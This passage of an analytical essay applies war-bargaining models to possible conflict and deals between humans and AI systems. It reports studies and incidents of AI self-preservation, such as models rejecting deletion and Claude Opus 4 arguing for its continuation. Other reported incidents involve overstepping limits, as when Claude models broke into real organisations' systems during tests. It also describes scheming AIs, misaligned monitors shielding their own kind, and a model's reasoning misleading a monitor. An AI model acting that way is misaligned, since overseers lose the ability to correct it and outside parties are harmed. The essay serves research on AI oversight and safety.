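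An AI that identifies with its weights survives a war only if it wins, so it expects 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6 from fighting, where 0.4 is the value it places on survival. A deal that preserves the checkpoint gives it its share plus 0.4, so it will accept any share above 0.2. If the deal lets humans delete the checkpoint, it gets only its share and needs more than 0.6. An AI that identifies with its model family survives in every case, so survival doesn't affect its choice between fighting and a deal.

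| The AI counts as itself | Smallest share it accepts if the deal keeps the checkpoint | Smallest share if the deal deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Its model family | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deleting the old checkpoint is a routine part of an upgrade for the second AI. For the first, it removes the whole bargaining range.

### Five answers to what "I" means

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether training can change what a model counts as itself. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each of five self-conceptions. The answers stated what "I" refers to and when that thing ends, and they filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

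They then put the models in hypothetical situations. In one, an operator proposed to replace the model's parameters (another word for its weights) and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets did the job equally well, and the operator left the decision to the model. These are the average rejection rates across the five models:

| Trained self-conception | The model ends when | Rejected the deletion |
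|---|---|---|
| Weights | no copy of its exact parameters exists | 71% |
| Instance | its running process ends | 59% |
| Preferences | nothing has those preferences | 23% |
| Goal | no system pursues that objective | 11% |
| Family | its lineage has no members left | 5% |
| None (untrained) | not specified | 53% |

Hao and Ho ran similar tests for the other four attributes. They report that training made models more likely to reject whatever would end the thing they identified with. The increase was 45 percentage points for the weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal.

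These reported increases over the untrained models don't match the paper's own model-by-model results. For weights, the average rose 18 points, from 53 to 71 percent. For preferences, it fell slightly, from 97 to 91 percent. The reported figures are closer to the gap between each trained variant and the average of the other four. The starting point is also uncertain because one untrained model reached a decision in only 9 of 64 answers about its parameters. The evidence is strong that training determines which losses a model resists, but weaker that it makes a model resist more than before.

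The models' answers about copies changed more clearly. Untrained models called an identical deployment "me" in under 1 percent of answers, compared with 70 percent for the variant trained on weights, 80 percent for goal and 83 percent for preferences. The family variant did so in 39 percent, often with the explanation that both deployments were parts of one self, and the instance variant never did.

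This affected whether a model would accept its own shutdown. The weights variant approved 74 percent of the time when an identical deployment would take over its work, even though the plan deleted its own parameters. That fell to 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated model. The instance variant, whose process would end either way, approved 11 percent of the time with the identical replacement and 5 percent with the unrelated one.

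The variants that could exist in several places were also more likely to approve a copy of themselves that served no purpose. On average, they did so in 42 to 53 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for untrained models. Gemma was an exception, since the untrained model approved 69 percent of the time and its four variants of this kind approved 12 percent or less.

### Building a successor

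In another test, the model was developing a more capable successor and had to choose how the successor would understand itself. In 96 percent of answers, untrained models chose to have it see itself as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator. The family, goal and preference variants did so in only 41 to 46 percent. In 43 to 48 percent of answers, these variants trained the successor to see itself as their continuation, and in 8 to 17 percent they made it put their instructions above the operator's.

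The scenario asked the model to decide and never told it to choose the operator, so Hao and Ho overstate the result when they describe the choice of continuation as going against the operator's instruction. The result still matters for bargaining, because a successor that a model builds as a continuation of itself may be more likely to honour the model's promises, but may also inherit its conflict with humans.

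A further test checked whether the model would pass on the attribute it identified with, such as its goal, or only the belief that a model is its goal. The family, goal and preference variants passed on the attribute itself in 94 to 98 percent of answers. They almost never chose to give a successor a different goal along with their own theory of identity.

All of these are forced choices in a single exchange, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. No model had tools or could act on its answer. Zhou and Ackerman's essay-writing experiment is a reason for caution, because models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

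### A trait that humans can set

A developer can influence what a model counts as itself before any bargaining begins, whereas a government negotiating with a rival state must largely accept that state's interests as given. In this study, influencing the model this way took 150 training steps. Humans can therefore partly choose the AI's disagreement point.

An AI that identifies with its running instance has little interest in copies or successors, but it resists being restarted and can't value a payment that arrives next year. An AI that identifies with its model family can make long agreements and accepts the loss of any one version, but it also has a reason to make sure many related models exist in the future. Identifying with the family therefore seems better for a lasting settlement but worse for preventing AI systems from accumulating power.

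Hao and Ho point out that Anthropic and OpenAI's public documents on how their models should behave don't specify what a model's "I" refers to. If developers leave this open, models will still pick up some self-conception from their other training.

Training can change an AI's self-conception, which makes it harder to rely on in a bargain. Anyone who downloads an open model can train a different self-conception into it, and a developer can reset its own model's after signing a deal. An AI that knows this has less reason to trust a developer's promise, since the developer could break it and then train the AI not to mind.

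### New leaders and new versions

States have a milder version of the problem whenever a new leader takes office. Wolford (2007), in *The Turnover Trap*, models crisis bargaining in which successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve and each leader's resolve is private information. In the model, a leader's chance of losing office depends on how the leader bargains and how conflicts turn out. Wolford takes the results as support for treating leaders, not states, as the basic units of international relations.

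New leaders have a reason to bluff about their resolve, and rivals have a reason to test them. Amanda Licht, who studied this trap with Wolford and Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, told Binghamton University that both leaders would rather avoid a real conflict. But the rival risks one because the chance to force concessions from a weak newcomer is so tempting. *Same as the Old Boss?*, the paper Licht wrote with Wolford and Wu, predicts that the danger depends on how the leader came to power. Among democracies, it predicts the most trouble from leaders with no connection to their predecessor's supporters.

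Suppose each new AI version has a 30 percent chance of holding out for 0.6 of the prize and otherwise settles for 0.4. As in the earlier example of private information, humans do best to offer 0.4 and accept a 30 percent risk of war. If the version stays in service, they run the risk only once because they then know its type. If a developer replaces it four times with versions whose types are unrelated, humans face the risk with each new version, and the chance of at least one war among the four is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 76 percent. Bluffing could push this higher, because a version that would settle for 0.4 might refuse at first to seem tougher.

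Unlike foreign ministries, developers can question a new version thousands of times before it takes over, and can decline to release it. This helps only if the version's answers in testing match how it negotiates, and current models' stated preferences are a poor guide to that.

Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, adds that successors can renegotiate the settlements they inherit, so the expected successor affects bargaining in the present. If a leader needs concessions to stay in office and the likely successor is more resolute, the rival may concede more than it has to in order to keep the current leader in power. If the likely successor is less resolute, the rival may attack to hasten the change in leadership.

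Humans might be tempted to keep an accommodating AI version in service longer than its abilities justify, or to retire a difficult one early. Retiring a version is much easier than deposing a foreign leader by war, at least while humans still control the servers. But a version that expects to be retired early for bargaining hard has a reason to seem accommodating, so humans would learn less from its behaviour.

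### What could bind a model series?

A treaty binds a state, so a new government inherits it along with the territory and the debts. Domestic courts can hold a government to some of its predecessor's promises. Between states, whether promises are kept depends largely on reputation. A model series lacks most of these mechanisms, though people could build substitutes.

| What binds states across governments | Possible counterpart for a model series |
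|---|---|
| A treaty that later governments inherit | Training each new version on the terms of the deal |
| Courts and domestic law | A company or foundation that can sue on the AI's behalf |
| The state's reputation | The record of the series, or of its developer |
| Voters who remove a leader caught cheating | A developer that retires a version caught cheating |

The last row has a formal basis in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, which considers foreign governments that refuse to cooperate with a cheating leader until that leader leaves office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, provided removal is easy enough, and cooperation can resume under someone new. Humans could treat model versions the same way.

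The prospect of future cooperation can hold a model version to a bargain only while that version expects to stay in service. Suppose an AI can gain 0.3 by breaking an agreement, and continued cooperation is worth 0.1 a month to it. With six months of service left, it would lose 0.6 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement. Once it receives sixty days' notice, it has only 0.2 left to lose, so it gains more by cheating. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) proves more generally that the possibility of permanent exit can make reputation useless even to a patient player whose every action others observe, although the paper also identifies conditions under which reputation keeps its full value.

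Humans could punish the whole series of models instead, for example by cutting the computing power they had promised to later versions. This would deter an AI that identifies with its model family but do little to deter one that identifies with its own running process. A penalty deters an AI only if it falls on something the AI counts as itself or otherwise cares about.

Political scientists have a related difficulty with reputation. *Leaders, States, and Reputations* (Wu and Wolford 2018) notes that it is often unclear whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the state, and that the choice affects what researchers conclude. With AI, the reputation could also belong to the developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept every promise to its models for ten years, a new version might reasonably trust the company despite having no record of its own.

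### Paying an AI that will soon be replaced

Some researchers have proposed deals meant to outlast the model version that makes them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims but are too weak to take power. Humans would pay such a system to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. The payment would go to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf.

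Most of the money would stay invested until investigators with better tools could check whether the AI had kept its side. The version could be retired in the meantime. The foundation, the stored weights, and the records of the AI's actions must last, so the arrangement depends on human institutions to persist instead of the AI.

Redwood Research argues that the prospect of replacement makes an early AI more willing to deal with humans. The AI's main alternative is to help a later system take power and hope that system shares its aims. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a successor takes over and a 10 percent chance that it would then serve the early AI's aims. That alternative is worth 2 percent of the prize. If humans offer 5 percent and the AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance of them keeping their word, the deal is worth 2.5 percent, and the AI should accept.

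The second probability depends on how the AI conceives of itself. Redwood Research considers convergence between generations almost impossible if the AI cares about itself. But an AI that identifies with its model family can care only about itself and still regard a successor's victory as its own. If it sees an 80 percent chance that a victorious successor would serve its aims, waiting is worth 16 percent, and humans would have to offer more than 32 percent. Developers who want to make deals with early systems therefore have a reason not to train them to identify with their model family.

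Developers also need a way to remind the AI of the deal while it is doing other work. Redwood Research thinks the best method is probably to train it on documents about the negotiation. But training changes the weights, so if an AI identifies with its exact weights, this method would replace the AI that made the deal with a different one.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a 2026 essay, offers a more hopeful view of making credible promises to AI systems but raises more concerns about the rest of the bargain. The human negotiators may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, such as resources in the distant future. An AI with money in a bank account has no legal standing to stop someone from taking it. The AI may also doubt that an offer is real, because developers can train false beliefs into it.

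The essay's remedy is to favour deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that the AI can verify and humans cannot take back. The AI then only has to behave better when humans make an offer, and to respond to whether they follow through, so it doesn't need stable goals across every context. For example, humans could pay at once for a demonstration that the AI can evade a monitor, so neither side would need to trust the other next year.

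Quick deals avoid the problem of persistence, but they can't replace a peace settlement. According to the essay, humans could probably confirm only in retrospect that an AI had kept a promise not to seize power, unless they greatly improved their oversight or reduced the AI's opportunities. War-bargaining models are mainly about this kind of restraint.

These are still proposals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that people have mostly discussed them at conference dinners and in online comment threads.

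### Promises to retired models

Developers have gone further with unilateral promises. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

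Safety was one of the company's reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes used harmful ones when the scenario left no ethical option.

The bargaining example suggests why preserving an AI's weights could help. An AI that identifies with its weights would not accept deletion for less than 0.6 of the prize, which leaves no room for a deal. If humans promise to keep its weights whatever happens, it will accept retirement for any share above 0.4. A promise that lapsed if the AI attacked would lower this to 0.2, because the AI would again have something to lose by fighting. Anthropic's promise has no such condition, so it makes retirement easier to accept but adds nothing to deterrence.

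The value of a promise to store a model's weights depends on what the AI considers itself to be. If it identifies with a running instance that is about to end, stored weights do nothing for it. The promise also lasts only as long as the company that made it, which could fail or be sold.

Anthropic has gone beyond storage for one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for one. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every future model, because the cost grows with each one it serves. Its *Model deprecations* page says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

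In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. They may instead have a different idea of what retirement ends, or training may only have taught them to give calmer answers. The explanation matters for a bargain because a model that has only learned to give calmer answers might still resist retirement when it has the chance.

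### Selection without a planner

The AI side might still behave like a persistent rational party even if no version lasts. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued similarly that firms can look as if they maximise profit even if their managers don't calculate how to, because firms that earn too far below the maximum go bankrupt. If AI variants that gain resources spread and others disappear, the AI population might look as if it were pursuing resources.

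Mohseni has a model of this process. Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share x<sub>a</sub>, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − x<sub>a</sub>, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread if

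σq < x<sub>a</sub>.

Misaligned variants spread unless the expected sanction is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to humans. A sanction can be any loss, including the developer retiring the variant or customers leaving it.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 0.2, the sanction is 0.5, and monitors at first detect 80% of misaligned variants. The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a rare misaligned variant keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The misaligned variant dies out because aligned variants keep 0.8.

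The result changes if the monitors come from the AI population. Misaligned monitors don't report their own kind, so when a fraction z of the population is misaligned, detection falls to 0.8 × (1 − z). The tipping point is

z = 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

| Misaligned share of the population | Expected sanction | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
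| 40% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Misaligned variants shrink towards zero if their share starts below half and take over if it starts above half. The takeover is slow at first. One round of growth raises a 60 percent share only to about 61 percent, which would be easy to miss.

A better deal for humans is more fragile. If aligned variants leave humans 0.3 instead of 0.2, the tipping point falls from a half to a quarter. At 0.4 or more, misaligned variants can spread even when very rare. Monitors from outside the population remove the tipping point, because detection then doesn't fall as misaligned variants spread.

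Selection might also favour particular self-conceptions. Suppose someone made every copy that the models in Hao and Ho's study approved. The weights variants would grow by a factor of 1.53 each round, and the untrained models by 1.15. If the weights variants began as 1 percent of the population, they would make up about 15 percent after ten rounds. This is only an illustration, since the study measured approval and no model made a copy.

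### Where the "as if" defence fails

Above the tipping point, the population leaves humans a little less in every round, which from outside looks like a rising power pressing its advantage. Below the tipping point, the misaligned variants' retreat looks like deterrence. Neither pattern requires any variant to have a plan, or even a preference about what happens to the population.

A population shaped only by selection stops resembling a rational actor when humans make a threat or a promise. If humans announce that sanctions will double next year, a rational actor can change its behaviour today, but the population changes only after the sanctions have taken resources from some of its members. Humans can therefore influence it only by carrying out threats, whereas the bargaining model explains peace largely through threats that nobody has to carry out.

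The population's history also matters, whereas a rational party's would not. Two AI populations may face identical payoffs and sanctions but differ in their share of misaligned variants, with 40 percent in one and 60 percent in the other. The first will end up leaving humans 0.2, and the second will leave them nothing. Humans who knew only the payoffs could not tell which one they faced.

Selection also needs many generations and some inheritance between them. Seven models in fifteen months are only a few generations, and a company's managers chose each model. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions and compares them to domestication. If developers mostly keep the models that customers pay for, the population of models will look as if it is pursuing sales, although the company is the one with a plan.

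The most serious failure is that selection favors whatever helps a variant, even if it harms the AI side as a whole. Suppose war would destroy a quarter of the prize and humans have a 20 percent chance of winning. Humans then expect 0.15 of the prize from fighting, so they keep the peace as long as they get more than that. The AI side expects 0.6 from war but could get almost 0.85 in peace, so a single rational party would never let the humans' share fall below 0.15.

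The AI side could instead consist of 100 equal variants that each leave humans 0.2 of what they control, with no sanctions for leaving less. A variant that leaves humans nothing keeps a quarter more and lowers the humans' total share by only 0.002. It grows faster than the others, and more variants like it appear. Once these variants control just over a quarter of the AI side's resources, humans get less than 0.15 and do better to attack. Both sides know the odds, and neither has broken a promise. The war happens because each variant bears only a small part of the losses, and nothing on the AI side can stop the spread of these variants in time.

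## What does the model miss when harm comes without a decision?

Selection can lead to war without any plan on the AI side, but in that example humans still decide to attack. AI could also do great harm when neither side has chosen conflict. A system might malfunction or misjudge what it is doing, and a government might mistake that failure for an attack and strike back. Or people might hand over control gradually, through millions of separate choices that each look sensible at the time.

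### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, an idea he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. These technologies are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, calls this view more pessimistic than high-reliability theory, its better-known rival in health care.

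The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), searched US national security archives and found a history of near-disasters with nuclear weapons and bombers. In *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the analyst Michael Krepon contrasts Sagan's work with that of the founders of deterrence theory, who "dealt mostly with rational, unitary actors".

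A false alarm in 1979 shows how such an accident can unfold. In 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, began linking its warning systems into one network. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. According to a memo to the president that the Archive also published, the network then worked as designed and automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

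According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the crews of US intercontinental missiles then went on the highest alert, and bomber crews boarded their planes. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape that simulated a full-scale attack into a computer doing live work. New procedures then kept training tapes off the main system.

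They did not end the false alarms, and three more incidents followed in May and June 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might mislead "from time to time". But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data, according to a memo quoted by Time.

Brown's reassurance depended on the last step being loosely coupled. People had a few minutes to compare the computer's warning with satellite data. If an AI system had controlled the response, or if the response had been due within seconds, the same tape could have started a war.

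### What a deal does to accident risk

Suppose, for illustration, that accidents have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a war or a disaster on that scale. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26 percent.

A settlement that only divides the prize doesn't change this figure, however generous it is. A settlement can reduce the risk if it also changes how people run the systems, for example by requiring a human check before any irreversible step. It can also increase the risk, for example by giving AI systems more power stations to run. The table adds a 2 percent yearly risk of deliberate war when there is no deal, and assumes that any deal removes that risk.

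| Arrangement | Yearly risk of deliberate war | Yearly accident risk | Chance of disaster in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| Deal that only divides the prize | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Deal that also makes operation safer | 0% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Deal that gives AI systems more to run | 0% | 2% | 45% |

A long run without disaster is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the risk of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46 percent.

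In the bargaining model, the parties have no reason to treat a dangerous peace differently from a safe one. In the basic example, humans expect 0.4 from war. If peace gives them a share of 0.5 but has a 10 percent chance of ending in accidental war, it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49, which is less than 0.5 but still more than 0.4. Any share above 0.4 likewise remains better than war, so the bargaining range does not change, and the parties sign the same deal they would have signed without the risk.

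Over two periods, accident risk can become a reason to attack. In the earlier example, humans who could hold the balance of power steady would get 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total, compared with 1.5 from a war now. If they would lose their entire second share in an accident, and the chance of one is above 12.5 percent, they do better by going to war. This assumes that victory would end the danger and that the war would not cause worse accidents. The second assumption is doubtful if the systems under attack run hospitals and power grids.

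### Models that took the real world for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. A further search found a fourth incident. In these tests, a model tries to get hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left them connected. The error was the reverse of NORAD's, where an exercise looked like a real attack.

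In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that judgement in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless, pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done, no coordination between instances, and no goal beyond the task. The assessment left out a separate incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

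To find out what had driven the models, researchers restarted them from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying case, behaved much the same when the signs that its environment was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had originally stopped as soon as it realised that its environment was real, but in most of the reruns it continued.

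The incidents were therefore partly accidents and partly misaligned choices. Nobody meant to connect the models to the internet. Once connected, they chose to enter other people's systems, and in some cases different evidence would have led them to choose otherwise. They were trying to finish an exercise, and there is no sign that they wanted anything humans could have offered in exchange for stopping. The bargaining model describes a different choice, between force and a settlement.

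An agreement would have done little to restrain a model that misjudged its situation in this way. A system that sincerely promised not to attack real companies could attack one it believed was simulated without thinking it had broken its promise. A threatened penalty has the same weakness. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic notes that its actions were also consistent with knowing it was not. If it did know, a penalty might have had some effect. For Claude Opus 4.7, a clear statement of which targets were allowed would probably have done more than any concession.

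Hägele and colleagues expected the failures of capable AI to look like industrial accidents. These incidents partly fit that description, but the mistakes were not random, since they consistently favoured carrying on with the task. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic also found that a version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting limits showed less biased reasoning. This kind of accident risk can therefore change from one version to the next, and a deal could require developers to reduce it.

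Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate independently. The company's conclusion was less favourable to its models in September than in July, which makes its judgment somewhat more credible.

### Accidents as threats

Rational-choice theorists can reply that they included accidents long ago. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it too, but it can take steps, such as fighting a limited war, that make a nuclear war more likely to start through error or panic. Similarly, someone in a rowing boat makes a more credible threat by rocking it than by saying they will drown everyone aboard.

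Schelling works out how large such a risk should be. Suppose humans demand that an AI group stop taking over power stations. If the group complies, it gets 0 and humans get 1. If it refuses and nothing happens, it gets 1 and humans get 0. If there is a disaster, the group gets −X and humans get −Y. Humans arrange for a refusal to lead to disaster with probability t. The group does better by complying if

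(1 − t) − tX < 0, which is the same as t > 1 / (1 + X).

If X is 9, any risk above 10 percent is enough.

The danger is that disaster may come even if the group complies, as a guard dog may bite visitors as well as burglars. Schelling assumes that this chance is proportional to the threat, so it can be written as g × t, where a higher g means less reliable machinery. Making the threat is worthwhile for humans only if

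(1 − gt) − gtY > 0, which is the same as t < 1 / (g(1 + Y)).

Suppose Y is also 9. If g is 0.2, the upper limit is 50 percent, and humans do best with a threat just above 10 percent. The chance of disaster is then about 2 percent if the group complies. If g is 1, the upper limit falls to 10 percent, and no threat is both large enough to work and small enough to be worth making. AI systems that misjudge their surroundings could have a high g, because they might be as likely to attack a group that had complied as one that had refused.

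Schelling also considers a risk that continues until the opponent gives in. A 1 percent risk each week adds up to about 4 percent over four weeks and 41 percent over a year. The threat makes sense only against an opponent who can comply quickly. An AI side made up of many groups, each waiting for the others to act, might not be able to comply quickly.

Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) describes a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the shared risk until one backs down or events get out of control. A side's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it will accept to prevail. If prevailing is worth 1 to it, backing down is worth 0 and disaster is worth −9, its resolve is 10 percent. If its opponent has the same payoffs except that disaster is worth −4, the opponent's resolve is 20 percent. When both sides know this, the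 less resolute one backs down at the start and there is no crisis. A crisis needs uncertainty about which side is more resolute, so this model also depends on private information.

In a later model, Powell adds a trade-off between power and risk, which decision-makers seem to have faced in some real crises. AI may sharpen this trade-off. A government that lets AI systems act without waiting for approval gains speed, and therefore strength, but also raises the risk that a confrontation escalates out of control. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) similarly models states that are willing to fight a conventional war even though it might escalate by accident into a nuclear one.

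These models show that rational-choice theory can handle accidents, but they do so by dropping the assumption that parties use force only by choice. The threat is credible because, in Schelling's words, the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". The possible sources of chance he lists include third parties and "imperfection in the machinery of decision". A perfectly unitary actor with perfectly reliable weapons could not make this kind of threat.

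The models also treat accident risk as something the parties can raise or lower during a crisis, which requires the parties to know about it. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, staff at a California base launched an Atlas missile on a test flight scheduled before the crisis. Crews at the surrounding launch sites were fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Sagan reports that leaders in Washington did not know about the launch. President Kennedy therefore could not have used this risk to pressure Moscow or reduced it by making concessions.

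A lot of accident risk also comes from ordinary operation. The training tape and the Claude incidents did not result from anyone's attempt to frighten an opponent. Backing down can reduce the risk that a crisis adds, but not the risk that existed before it.

Leaders are also a source of chance. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that emotions can affect a crisis in ways that contradict the rational theory, and McDermott emphasises that leaders differ in self-control and risk tolerance. Arms Control Wonk recounts an incident from the Cuban crisis in which three Soviet submarine officers voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while the US Navy was using depth charges to force them to the surface. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, blocked the attack by voting no. Dividing the decision among people with different temperaments was a safeguard, and three copies of one model would be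 a weaker one because they might all vote the same way.

Scholars still disagree about how often accidents lead to great wars. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on this question, including the July crisis of 1914, and observes that Schelling's threat depends on inadvertent war being a serious possibility. AI accidents are worrying however that dispute is resolved, because an accident can do enormous damage without starting a war. But if leaders have usually kept control of the final decision, the most dangerous moment may come after an accident, when they decide how to respond.

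### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that AI systems deliberately attack a power grid, and a 10 percent chance of an accident that looks the same. If the grid fails in this way, the chance that someone intended it is about

1 / (1 + 10) = 9 percent.

That may be enough to start a war. Suppose a government thinks that ignoring a real attack would be nineteen times as bad as striking at AI systems that had only malfunctioned. It then does better to strike whenever it puts the chance of a real attack above 5 percent, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. Such a government goes to war after every incident of this kind. The chance of war is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9 percent in any year and 68 percent over ten years. About ten in eleven of these wars begin over an accident.

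Bargaining theory can explain this case better than it can explain a pure accident, because someone decides to fight. After the grid fails, both sides would still do better with a settlement than with a war. The government could demand compensation and an inspection instead of striking. But it may refuse to wait if it thinks a real attacker would use the delay to attack again.

Safer systems can make each incident look more suspicious. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 1 percent, and another government strikes after an incident only if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the incident was deliberate. With accidents at 10 percent a year, that chance is about 9 percent, so the government holds back. If engineers halve the accident rate to 5 percent, the chance rises to about 17 percent, and the government strikes after every incident. The yearly chance of war then rises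 from zero to about 6 percent. Holding back is also risky, because an attacker who knows that the government always blames accidents can disguise an attack as one.

After a US bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to make sure that neither would mistake a future nuclear accident for the start of an attack. In 1971 they signed an agreement to reduce that risk.

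A similar agreement for AI might require operators to share records of every serious incident. Suppose that the records support an innocent explanation after 90 percent of accidents, but after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, because forging them is difficult. If they do support one, the chance of a deliberate attack falls from 9 percent to

(1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) = 1.1 percent.

If the records do not support an accident, the probability of a real attack rises to 47 percent. The government with the 5 percent threshold now strikes only in that case, so it strikes in about 1.9 percent of years instead of 10.9 percent. About half of these strikes respond to real attacks.

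The benefit depends on how hard the records are to forge. If an attacker could forge them convincingly half the time, the 1.1 percent would rise to 5.3 percent, and this government would strike even after seeing the records.

The 2026 incidents show some practical difficulties with such a system. One of the four happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A later search covered about 481 million. Reports that arrive months late are useful to engineers, but not to a government that must decide within hours whether to retaliate.

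A system's own explanation can also mislead readers. One automated monitor that Anthropic tested flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Shared records would therefore have to include what a system did, and inspectors should give less weight to its stated reasons.

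Unlike private information, which one side knows, the cause of an AI incident may be unclear even to the side responsible for it. Anthropic had the complete transcripts and could rerun its models, but it still changed its conclusion within two months, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A government that asked the company for an honest answer in the first week would have received one that the company later withdrew.

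AI systems could misread humans in the same way. If a data centre lost power because of a storm, the systems running there might treat it as the start of a shutdown. Agreements on incident reporting would therefore need to cover human failures as well.

### Losing control without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans might lose control without an accident or an attack. Companies replace workers with AI and later let it make business decisions. AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Governments leave more of their work to AI, and have less reason to represent citizens whose labour they no longer depend on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to stop this. They think the loss would be permanent and might end in human extinction.

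The bargaining model could miss such a decline entirely. Suppose humans hold 0.8 of the prize in peace and could expect 0.6 from a war. Each year they give up 3 percent of their influence, and both numbers fall by 3 percent. After thirty years they hold 0.32 and could expect 0.24 from a war. In each of those years, humans prefer some peaceful division to fighting. They lose 60 percent of what they had, even though they refuse no offers and the AI side attacks no one.

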